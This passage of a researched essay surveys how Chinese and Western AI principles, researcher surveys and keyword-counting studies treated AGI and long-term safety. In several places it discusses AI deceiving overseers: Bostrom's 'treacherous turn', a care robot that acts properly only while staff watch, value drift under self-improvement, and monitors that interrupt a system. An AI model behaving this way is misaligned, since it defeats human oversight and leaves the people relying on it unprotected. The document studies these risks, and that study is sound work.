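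Zhou's remedy is more drastic than anything in the Asilomar principles, whose signatories wanted people to develop advanced AI carefully. It also depends heavily on the claim about existing methods. If ordinary commercial work can produce general ability, a company might reach it by improving its products every year, without deciding to build strong AI.

Huang had also considered the dangers when writing about a "superbrain" in 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a profile of three prominent researchers. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Such a machine could run indefinitely, cooperate with others on any scale and repeatedly improve itself. Huang hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, but conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels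 or devils remains to be seen".

Huang's arguments about self-improvement are the same as Bostrom's, but Huang hoped that a superbrain would be broad-minded, which Bostrom had tried to rule out. If intelligence and goals vary independently, a superbrain could be far more intelligent than people without being more generous. Huang gave no reason to expect broad-mindedness to come with greater ability.

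Huang later became more worried about the risks but did not give up the goal. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a later interview, Huang said the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, worried about control for a different reason. In a 2022 speech, also described in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhang said researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary neural networks. Zhang gave algorithmic bias and deepfakes as examples. Zhang, who was also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, thought the problem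 would persist because people who want intelligent machines have to give them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". On this view, making a machine perfectly corrigible would make it less intelligent.

### A technical paper on the risks of AGI

Huang returned to the subject with Gao Wen, another leading computer scientist at Peking University, and five co-authors in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai et al., 2021). The paper appeared just after the main period of the principles and drew directly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its Chinese title has "strong AI" where the English has "artificial general intelligence", and *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", where the English has "security". Someone searching English titles for "AI safety" would therefore miss one of the Chinese papers closest to the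 long-term safety agenda.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues identified three sources of danger. The first is that people cannot explain what a model is doing, so they cannot rule out that something else has influenced its objective. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware, which they illustrated with a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its computer to store. The third is "uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness". They feared that a system able to redesign itself would soon be beyond human understanding, and that nobody could be sure it would still obey once it was conscious.

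They called this last possibility a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for a scenario in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. Bostrom's version does not require consciousness. A system with the wrong objective has a reason to behave well only while people can still correct it. Liu Yuqing and colleagues added consciousness as a condition, which makes the danger seem more remote, because nobody knows how to build or measure consciousness.

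In other passages, their argument did not depend on AGI being conscious. They compared people and AGI to an employer and an employee whose interests may differ. An AGI could choose its behaviour strategically, so people could not predict how it would act later by watching it during early tests. For example, a care robot might empty the medicine cups properly when staff are in the room but not when they are away.

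They also borrowed an example of a misspecified objective: a system told to make people smile could make them happy, or it could stimulate their facial muscles. Some of China's most senior AI researchers were therefore familiar by 2021 with the argument that was missing from every Chinese set of principles.

Their first remedy was to limit what a system can do. One network would hold the system's values and another would carry out its actions. Because the values would be hard to inspect, engineers would put explicit rules on the second network to ensure that each action was acceptable. A monitor would interrupt the system if its behaviour departed from the values in the first network. IEEE's AGI committee had wanted such restrictions only as a backup, and the care robot example suggests why. Lifting a cup and putting things in a bin are both acceptable for a robot that tidies up, so rules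 applied to each action separately might let it throw away the tablets.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues then went through four ways of choosing a system's motives, all from Bostrom:

- **Direct specification:** people write down the rules or the goal. The authors doubted that anyone could get this right first time, since even "harm" and "human" are hard to define.
- **Domesticity:** people give the system modest ambitions, so that it keeps within set limits.
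- **Augmentation:** people start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Its motives might not survive the change.
- **Indirect normativity:** people specify a process for working out the right standards and leave the system to carry it out.

The paper does not settle on any of these, and its treatment of how to give a system human values is weaker still. It calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible route, but soon afterwards says that imitating the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper is similarly inconsistent about consciousness, describing it in one place as something to develop by teaching AI how to learn and in another as the reason AI escapes control. The paper also concludes that AGI should serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative,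 which conflicts with its advice to build AGI from methods for learning to learn.

English-speaking researchers had no complete solution either. The paper is more useful as evidence of what its authors took seriously than as a solution. They wrote bluntly that universities and companies in China paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI safety, and that the country was behind the international frontier in AGI safety research.

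### Yi Zeng and harmony with machines

Yi Zeng led the work on the Harmonious AI Principles of 2018, which say that people and future AI owe each other consideration. Zeng and two co-authors defended this idea in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published the same year. They complained that existing principles centred on human beings and overlooked the coming transformation of human society. They wanted designers to consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

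IEEE had taken nearly the opposite position, and Zeng and co-authors quoted its advice that systems should not have rights equal to human rights. They also found some precedents for a broader view. The Montreal Declaration of 2017 promoted the well-being of all sentient creatures, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence expected AI itself to follow the organization's ethical guidelines if AI was to become a member of society.

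In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traced the idea of harmony to Confucius and extended it from families and governments to people and AI. Zeng compared it with the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of ubuntu, and associated the view of AI as a competitor or enemy mainly with Western countries. Zeng described a future in which machines would become more human and people more mechanical until both were "conscious living becomings".

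In the same presentation, Zeng came very close to the argument from misspecified objectives. Zeng quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should make sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Zeng's example was Chinese food delivery, where the planning software's objective is speed and doesn't include the riders' lives. When some riders deliver faster, the software requires the same speed from the others and penalises those who are late. Riders then break traffic rules to keep up, and may die.

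Zeng, however, attributed the failure to a lack of understanding, because the software processes information but does "not know what it means to kill people". This suggests that a machine with real understanding would behave better. According to the long-term safety agenda, that does not follow, because a machine could fully understand what death means and still give it no weight. The delivery case partly supports this view, since the company could remove much of the danger by penalising accidents as well as delays, without giving the software any understanding of death.

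Harmony has a similar difficulty as a safety measure. People who treat a machine with consideration can expect the same in return only if the machine is able and inclined to give it. Being kind to the care robot would not stop it from tipping tablets into the bin. People may still have a moral duty to be considerate to a machine that can suffer, and a conscious machine might have a reason to turn on people who mistreated it.

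Zeng's concern about extinction is much better documented after 2020 than between 2017 and 2020. In a 2023 briefing to the United Nations Security Council, quoted by MIRI, Zeng said AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng explained that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". Here Zeng still treats superintelligence as a party to a relationship that needs reasons to be considerate. Zeng also signed the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

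Later statements continued to stress the idea of living machines. In January 2023, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, warned in its *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* that people would probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". In a 2026 interview excerpted by China Daily, Zeng described superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness.

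### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Outspoken scientists may not be typical. English-speaking readers also learned of some Chinese thinkers through translators who had noticed similarities to their own debates. Ding devoted a newsletter issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to Zhao Tingyang, a Chinese philosopher who treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding was then a graduate student at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Zhao's essay shows that this view had a serious advocate in China, but not how many people agreed.

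Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and, on a larger scale, in 2023. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar group about ethics and governance in 2019. Only Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, surveyed people in China specifically.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who could take part | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
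| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| Baobao Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Zeng and Sun | May to July 2021 | Anyone who had the link | 1,032 | Unknown |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. For respondents from Asia the figure was 30 years, and for those from North America it was 74.

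This gap is limited evidence about China. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so their Asian group included Chinese graduates working in California, as well as people from other Asian countries. They contacted researchers who published at English-language conferences, which left out anyone who published only in Chinese. Estimates also depended heavily on wording, rising from 45 years to 122 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. Nor does an early estimate necessarily show worry, since someone who expects human-level AI soon may look forward to it.

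Another question in the 2016 survey was closer to the long-term safety agenda. Grace and colleagues showed respondents a short argument by Stuart Russell that capable systems are dangerous if their objectives do not match human values, whether or not they are conscious. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem. The figure covers all regions, but it shows that the argument had support well beyond the institutes that specialised in it. The typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

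Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran their survey a few months after the Beijing and national principles came out. They found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, while in 2016, 48% had wanted more priority for research on AI's risks. Part of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. Respondents who wanted more work on safety may also have been thinking of reliable self-driving cars.

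In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 2016 answers had implied a date of about 2061. The typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Fewer than one in six of the people contacted replied, and those most interested in the future of AI may have been the most likely to respond.

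### A survey in China

Zeng and Sun posted a 13-question survey online and shared the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app, including with their own contacts. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so the response rate can't be calculated. Fewer than a third of respondents were AI scholars or developers, and 38% worked outside both research and AI development. The sample also included 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, whom the researchers invited through those bodies.

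About 77% of respondents said that people should develop strong AI, and 68% said it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% gave both answers. That view is closer to Huang's than to Zhou's, because Zhou had taken the danger as a reason to stop.

Support was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but there were only about 55 of them. People with academic honours were slightly more likely than the whole sample to see an existential risk, at 72%, but the difference means little in such a small group. Even in a random sample of 60 people, chance could easily move the figure by ten percentage points.

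The 68% also can't be compared directly with the 5% that Grace and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses a risk, yes or no, and someone who thought the chance of extinction was 5% could reasonably answer yes. The two surveys therefore don't show whether the Chinese respondents were more worried than the conference authors or just as worried.

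Translation adds to the difficulty. Zeng and Sun defined strong AI by its abilities, to include both human-level AI and superintelligence. In Chinese discussions, though, the term often suggests a machine with a mind. Some participants doubted that anyone could build strong AI because they believed machines cannot have consciousness or emotions. Grace and colleagues had asked only about machines that outperform workers, and a respondent could imagine such machines without consciousness or emotions.

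Zeng and Sun's figures don't support their conclusion that Chinese participants expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere. They reported that 89% chose a date up to and including the option "after 2120", and compared this with a foreign survey in which the 90% point for AI researchers was 2109. But "after 2120" covers any later date, however distant, so the 89% shows only that about one in nine participants did not choose a date. The most common answer was 2050, close to what Grace and colleagues found in 2023.

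The free-text answers are the best evidence of what participants feared. Participants mentioned loss of control most often, ahead of unemployment and inequality. People with honours gave reasons such as a lack of trustworthy guarantees, machines that become self-aware, and competition with people for resources. Bostrom had also predicted competition for resources, but in the answers that Zeng and Sun quote, nobody explains why a machine would compete for them or mentions a badly chosen objective.

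## What studies counting topics across many documents found

The texts examined so far are a small part of the dozens of AI principles that appeared between 2017 and 2020, so their treatment of safety may not be typical. Several teams compared larger collections by topic coding, which means recording the topics each document mentions, using either keyword searches or human readers. They found that most documents mention safety in some form. Coverage of AGI is harder to judge because only one of the early studies had a category for it. In that study, most documents covered neither AGI nor superintelligence.

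### How a keyword count works

Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an early keyword count, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, in December 2018. It covered 27 documents, of which 13 came from universities, professional bodies and non-profits, 10 from companies and 4 from governments. They left out technical standards and older principles for robots. They took the headings of the principles from each document and added explanatory text where a heading made little sense alone.

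They then defined ten topics and chose keywords for each by hand. Seven were humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. The other three matter most for long-term safety.

| Topic | Keywords chosen by hand |
|---|---|
| Safety | safety, validation, verification, test, controllability, under control, control the risks, human control |
| Security | security, cybersecurity, cyberattack, hacks, confidential |
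| AGI/ASI (artificial superintelligence) | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

A document may discuss a topic without using any of the chosen words, so the researchers widened the lists with word2vec. This program turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The researchers used vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Words that appear in similar company get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

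cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the length of the vector. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If each word had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

The program ranked other words by their similarity to each keyword. The researchers read down the ranking until they reached a word that clearly meant something else, and discarded everything below it. They also added some phrases. The list for "fairness" included both "fair" and "unfair", because opposites tend to appear in similar sentences. Including "unfair" is not a problem here, since a document that condemns unfair treatment is discussing fairness.

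A document counted as covering a topic if any term on the widened list appeared in it at least once. Its coverage score was the percentage of the ten topics it covered. A long discussion of superintelligence and a passing mention of it count the same. A promise to test a product for racial bias would count as safety, because "test" is a safety keyword.

The researchers themselves pointed out similar problems. "Race" can refer to an arms race or to ethnicity. The Asilomar signatories used "self-improvement" for something they feared in machines, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence used it for something it asked of its own members.

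### The results of the 2018 count

The researchers report in the body of the paper that one document covered all ten topics, but their abstract describes none of the documents as complete. Both can be true, because a document can touch on every topic and still lack something that others include. IBM's principles, for example, include a prediction that its systems will not realistically attain consciousness, which none of the ten topics covers. The researchers do not name the document that covered all ten in their text, but the Asilomar principles are a likely candidate, since they mention superintelligence as well as privacy, cooperation and shared prosperity.

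The low figure for AGI depends partly on which pages the team used. They took only the general principles from version 2 of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, which left out its chapter on AGI. Their method could therefore have recorded IEEE as not addressing AGI.

The team also compared how often different kinds of issuer mentioned each topic. Companies mentioned collaboration more often, and security and privacy less often. Governments mentioned security more often, and mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit issuers did. These differences are weak evidence because there were only four government documents, and comparing three groups on ten topics makes 30 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of those would look significant by chance.

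The researchers cautioned that a low score might only reflect a different emphasis, but still concluded that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously. A keyword count can't show this, because a company may test its products thoroughly without promising to in its principles, or may promise to test them and not do it.

They recommended that universities and companies pay more attention to safety, and called for "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence so that people could prepare for the risks. Less than six months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles that encouraged research on AGI and superintelligence and said that "strategic designs" should be considered. Zeng, the study's first author, was the lead drafter of these principles and so helped to fill a gap the study had identified. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology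 Development of AI in China*, a later Chinese review, describes the topic analysis alongside the Beijing and national principles.

### What human readers counted as safety

Human readers can consider context, but their results still depend on the categories they set up. Jobin and colleagues attached short codes to passages in 84 documents and grouped the codes into eleven principles. They placed safety under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, along with security, protection, precaution and several other codes. A document that promised to keep customers' data secure could therefore be counted under the same principle as one that warned about machines nobody can stop.

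Non-maleficence appeared in 60 of the 84 documents. When issuers specified a harm, they usually meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. A few mentioned the loss of skills, damage to infrastructure, or technology advancing faster than regulation. Jobin and colleagues had no category for AGI or existential risk, although their collection included the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter.

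"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (2019) lists "aligning AI with human values" as one of several ways to promote beneficence, the duty to do good. This placement suits the social sense of alignment. In the technical sense, alignment is mainly meant to prevent harm, so a reader who looked only at the paper's results on harm would miss the mention of alignment.

RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI* explains that the Beijing AI Principles came out after Jobin and colleagues had finished their analysis. That does not explain why the analysis also omits earlier statements by Baidu and Tencent. RealKM also judged the Beijing text consistent with the eleven principles. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the text's most unusual part, which concerns AGI, a topic none of the eleven covers.

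*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a Harvard study led by Jessica Fjeld, sorted 36 documents into eight themes. The sample included several Chinese texts, such as the Beijing AI Principles. Fjeld's team treated safety and security as a single theme and found it in 81% of the documents. Under the theme of professional responsibility, the team also recorded whether each document included a call for designers to consider long-term effects. This category is closer to the long-term safety agenda than anything in the review by Jobin and colleagues, but it is not specific to AGI and can include long-term effects of any kind, such as effects on jobs.

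Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found safety or cybersecurity in 16 of them. Human oversight, control or auditing appeared in 12, and a group of topics that included military use and an AI arms race in 8. The only Chinese text was the Beijing AI Principles, which Hagendorff included to represent one of three AI "superpowers". Hagendorff excluded guidelines that were not in English and acknowledged that this biased the selection towards Western documents.

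| Review | Documents | Category that included safety | Documents in that category | Chinese documents | Category for AGI or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | None | No |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Safety and security | 81% | Several | No, only for long-term effects in general |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Safety, cybersecurity | 16 (73%) | One | No |

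The three percentages are similar even though the teams used different samples and definitions. They show that AI principles commonly promised some form of safety or security, but all three categories are too broad to show which dangers the issuers had in mind. In Hagendorff's table, for example, the OpenAI Charter, whose main subject is AGI, gets the same mark for safety as a 75-word list from Microsoft.

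### A mistaken finding about AGI

Hagendorff went further than the other reviewers and reported that the guidelines did not discuss AGI at all. The 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* called the lack of discussion of AGI and existential threats the most striking omission.

The claim is wrong for at least four guidelines in the sample. The Beijing AI Principles name AGI and superintelligence, the Asilomar principles mention existential risks, the OpenAI Charter is about AGI throughout, and the 2016 version of Ethically Aligned Design has a chapter on the subject. Hagendorff's rule was to ignore isolated mentions, except in guidelines so short that they contained nothing else. This exception should have applied to the Beijing, Asilomar and OpenAI texts, which are 766, 646 and 441 words long. Hagendorff's table has no row for AGI, so the claim is probably based on a general impression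 of the documents, not a check of each one.

Hagendorff suggested that AGI was missing from the guidelines because computer scientists had written most of them, and that "real" experts generally considered strong AI a rather absurd idea. The survey by Grace and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation, since most of the machine-learning researchers who answered took Russell's argument about misaligned objectives seriously. In the published version, Hagendorff partly defended the supposed omission by arguing that AGI was speculative, but added that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some AGI research.

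*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) later repeated the mistake in its summary of earlier work, and none of its own categories could have revealed the error.

### Larger and more recent reviews

Later studies examined more documents, up to 200 in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, 2023). Larger samples are more representative, but researchers still can't find topics they don't look for.

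*AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report by Ienca and Vayena (2020) for the Council of Europe, covered 116 documents. They combined human reading with an automatic search based on the codes from their earlier review with Jobin, and counted a theme as present after a single match. The codes still included nothing on AGI. They accepted only documents in seven European languages, which ruled out Chinese originals. They also excluded documents from intergovernmental organisations, such as the OECD AI Principles.

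Tidjon and Khomh searched 100 documents from 29 countries and found 521 occurrences of 33 keywords. The United States had 167. China ranked fifth with 27, just behind Canada with 29 and Germany with 28. These totals depend as much on how many documents each country contributed as on its concerns. The keywords included "controllability" and "human oversight" but not AGI, superintelligence or existential risk.

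Tidjon and Khomh counted any word that contained "safe" as a reference to safety, which would include "safeguards". In one of the documents they studied, a South African research institute asks for safeguards to balance the opportunities and risks of AI, which is much more general than asking for safe systems.

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined the official AI documents of 11 countries and the European Union and reported that none addresses AGI. They searched for ten words, including "risk", "safe" and "secure" but not "AGI", so they must have reached this conclusion by reading the texts. The laws and policies they studied are recent, so they are not evidence of what drafters thought in 2019, but the result suggests that governments continued to avoid the term.

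The Chinese figures show that word counts can depend on translation. In the document that Koundouri and colleagues used for China, "safe" makes up 0.139% of the words and "risk" 0.046%, which fits a text of about 2,160 words in which "safe" occurs three times and "risk" once. The figure for "secure" is zero, possibly because the translator rendered anquan as "security", which a search for "secure" would miss.

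### The claim of deep convergence

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) makes the strongest case for agreement between cultures. Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found "deep ethical convergence" on ten themes, including fairness, transparency, safety and "long-term responsibility". The data came from the Linking AI Principles project, which by then held more than 100 documents, including some from Baidu and Tencent.

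The evidence for this is weaker than a count would have been, because Younas identified the themes by interpreting the project's keyword categories and gives no figures for how many Chinese or Western documents mention each theme. Zeng's team chose the original categories because they expected to find them in many documents, so a reading of those categories will tend to produce a list of common themes even if the documents differ on everything else.

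Younas allows that the shared words may have different meanings across traditions. Fairness, for example, may come from individual rights in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. For Younas, it is enough that all of them recognise fairness as a question worth discussing together. This standard is reasonable for starting a conversation between cultures, but too low for deciding whether two governments want the same safety measures.

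Fear of AGI is not part of the convergence either. Elsewhere in the paper, Younas associates that fear mainly with Western thought and argues that many other traditions treat the arrival of a powerful being as a moral test or a renewal. This argument is about religious and philosophical traditions, and living people may think quite differently. For example, most Chinese respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey saw strong AI as an existential risk.

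### The 2018 keywords applied to three texts

The table compares a keyword count with a closer reading of the Beijing AI Principles, China's national principles in DigiChina's translation, and the OECD Recommendation of 2019. The first four rows use the keywords from 2018, and the rest use the six questions.

| | Beijing AI Principles | National principles | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
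| Safety keywords | Yes: "safety", "controllability" | Yes: "safety", "controllability" | Yes: "safety" |
| Security keywords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI/ASI keywords | Yes: "AGI", "superintelligence" | No | No |
| Topics covered, out of ten | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Names AGI or superintelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Treats an AI's objectives as a source of danger | No | No | No |
| Asks that people be able to override or shut down a system | No | No | Not explicitly |
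| Mentions catastrophic or irreversible harm | No | No | No |
| Calls for research on future risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warns against a race | Yes | No | No |
| Questions answered "yes", out of six | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The three texts look almost identical by the 2018 method, with coverage of 100%, 90% and 90%. All of them mention privacy, fairness, cooperation and the other general topics at least once. They differ more on the six questions, where even the Beijing text scores only three out of six.

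The keyword search and a human reading differ most clearly on the national principles. The principles call for continuous research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI, so a human reader answers yes to the question about future risks. The keyword search found nothing under AGI because the drafters used neither of the expected terms. Widening the keyword list by word similarity would probably not have helped, since "more" and "advanced" appear in all kinds of sentences.

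Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. When used to find texts that call for research on future risks, the AGI keywords have a recall of 50%, because they match the Beijing text but not the national one, and a precision of 100%. When used to find texts that explicitly require an override, the safety keywords have a precision of zero, because they match all three documents and none has such a requirement. Three texts are too few to estimate the method's general accuracy, but they show that it can both miss relevant documents and include irrelevant ones.

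Adding "advanced AI" to the keyword list would improve recall by matching the national principles. It would also reduce precision by matching documents from any government that wanted its industry to build more advanced AI, including for economic reasons. The project's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* website partly addresses this by letting users compare documents by paragraph as well as by keyword and topic. A user who started from the Beijing clause on long-term planning might then find the similar clause in the national principles.

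The Beijing text warns against a "malicious AI race", but none of the ten topics is about competition between developers, and the researchers treated "race" in this sense as part of collaboration. The Beijing text therefore gets the same mark as the other two, which only recommend cooperation.

Small choices, such as whether to read only the headings or which translation to use, can also change the result. The Beijing academy names AGI under the heading "Long-term Planning", so a count based only on headings would miss it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' translation of the national principles uses the misleading phrase "social security", which would be enough to put the document in the same security category as texts about hackers.

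### Shared words and missing topics

The main objection to topic coding is that documents can use the same words to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own results. They found that issuers agreed on five broad principles but differed substantially over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom or what they applied to, and how people should carry them out. They also noticed that issuers seldom explained which principle should take priority in a conflict. An issuer that wants to avoid harm regardless of the benefits and one that wants to weigh risks against benefits would both count as supporting safety, although they might disagree about whether to release the same product.

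Research papers provide further evidence that communities can share vocabulary without working together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 with 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics. A language model then removed the matching papers it judged to be about neither subject, leaving 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Both communities use the word "alignment", but about 83% of collaborations between authors were within one community. The language model's check would also have helped with AI principles, for example by rejecting "safeguards" as a reference to safe systems.

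Even if two issuers mean different things by "safe", counts can still show which topics are absent. If neither issuer uses any word for AI that exceeds human ability, neither has raised the subject openly. Absence is therefore stronger evidence than presence, as long as someone has searched the whole document for every likely term. The early studies often failed to do this. Jobin and colleagues had no coding category for AGI. Zeng's team used only part of IEEE's document, and its keywords would have missed the phrase "more advanced" AI in the national principles.

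Despite these weaknesses, the 2018 finding that few issuers mentioned AGI is probably correct. Later texts from the OECD, Baidu, Megvii and China's industry alliance did not mention it either. The finding is weaker evidence about how widely issuers shared the agenda's technical concerns, which Amodei and colleagues had explained without relying on superintelligence. To measure that, researchers would need separate codes for badly specified objectives and for systems that resist being switched off, and none of the published lists of keywords or categories includes them.

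## Who drafted the principles, and what was cut

Topic counts show that many sets of principles share words, but not how the words got there. Two committees may use the same phrase because one had read the other's work, because they shared a member, or because they faced the same problem separately. Ordinary requests are weak evidence of contact, since anyone who puts robots among pedestrians, in Beijing or in Brussels, will soon want a way to stop them. Unusual ideas are better evidence. For example, few people come to fear that a machine will lose its original values while redesigning itself unless they have read or met someone who already had that fear.

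### IEEE's AGI committee

IEEE names Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah as chairs of the committee responsible for the AGI chapter in the drafts of Ethically Aligned Design. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to biographies compiled by the Future of Life Institute (2019). Mallah worked for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar meeting. The committee cited several works by Bourgon's colleagues at MIRI, including the paper on corrigibility by Soares et al.

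The chapter matches the long-term safety agenda because people from the institutes behind that agenda led the committee. It is good evidence that IEEE was willing to publish their concerns, but not that engineers in general shared them. IEEE launched the project in April 2016 to "move beyond the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding autonomous systems, and hoped to reduce fear of them. This may be one reason the chapter is milder than Bostrom's book.

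Mallah also sat on the project's executive committee, so the AGI committee had someone in the leadership when the First Edition left out its chapter. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist who reportedly opposed a passage on AGI in the European Union's guidelines at about the same time, was also on the executive committee. There is no evidence that she objected to IEEE's chapter, but since she and Mallah were both members, the project's leaders probably disagreed about AGI.

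By version 2, the project had grown from about 100 experts to more than 250, including new members from China. IEEE did not say which committees these new members joined, but any of them who read the complete draft would have seen its AGI chapter.

### A European draft on longer-term concerns

The European Union's guidelines are a useful comparison because an early draft is public and several participants have described the negotiations. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write them. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published for consultation on 18 December, has a short section on "potential longer-term concerns".

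The section lists three such concerns: artificial consciousness; artificial moral agents, which would form moral judgements and act on them; and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The experts called these concerns speculative and possibly very improbable, but said the harm could be very great. They recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty.

A footnote adds a technical argument that self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". A machine that designs a more powerful successor has to pass on its objectives, and so does each successor. If each generation passes them on correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that the original objectives survive 100 generations is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The 99% is invented, but the example illustrates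 why careful work on the first machine might not be enough. Bostrom had argued that a capable system would try to keep its goal unchanged, but it could still fail.

This is value alignment in the technical sense, and the footnote treats an AI's objectives as a source of danger. Neither the OECD nor any of the Chinese issuers did so in their principles.

The draft's section on human oversight includes another technical concern. The experts wanted systems to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", but they did not connect this to AGI. The care robot that empties medicine cups properly only while staff are watching would fail this requirement. Amodei and colleagues had discussed a similar problem, which they called scalable oversight.

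Part of the section on longer-term concerns can be traced to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), Metzinger had called the creation of artificial consciousness "highly problematic from an ethical perspective" because it might lead to artificial suffering. The draft's footnote on consciousness uses almost the same words and gives the same reason. A later version of the paper, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, recommends reading from the Effective Altruism Foundation and a survey of AGI projects by Seth Baum, both close to the long-term safety agenda.

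Metzinger's main worry, described in the footnote on consciousness, was that machines might suffer and need rights, whereas Bostrom and the researchers at MIRI were mainly concerned with harm to people. Metzinger also kept consciousness separate from the danger of self-improving AGI, which several Chinese researchers had not done.

### How the European passage shrank

The experts warned readers of the draft that the section was "highly controversial" among them and asked for comments on it. The whole draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the public was as divided over AGI as the experts were. The experts argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last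 hour of their last meeting, in March 2019. Most of them accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but could not agree that AGI was one.

The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They keep a few sentences on longer-term concerns and recommend assessing these concerns regularly, but they drop the argument that self-improving AGI might lose its alignment, and the main text no longer names AGI. According to a footnote, some members regard strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while many others find this unrealistic.

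The journalists Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, give a more dramatic account in *No red lines*. They report that Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. They also write that the section disappeared completely, which is an exaggeration. Smuha confirms the long argument but does not mention a threat to withdraw.

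Floridi defended the guidelines the following month in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, which cites a newspaper article by Metzinger and replies to critics who found the guidelines weak, too general and unoriginal. The paper does not mention the long-term passage or the alleged threat, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Klöver and Fanta's account.

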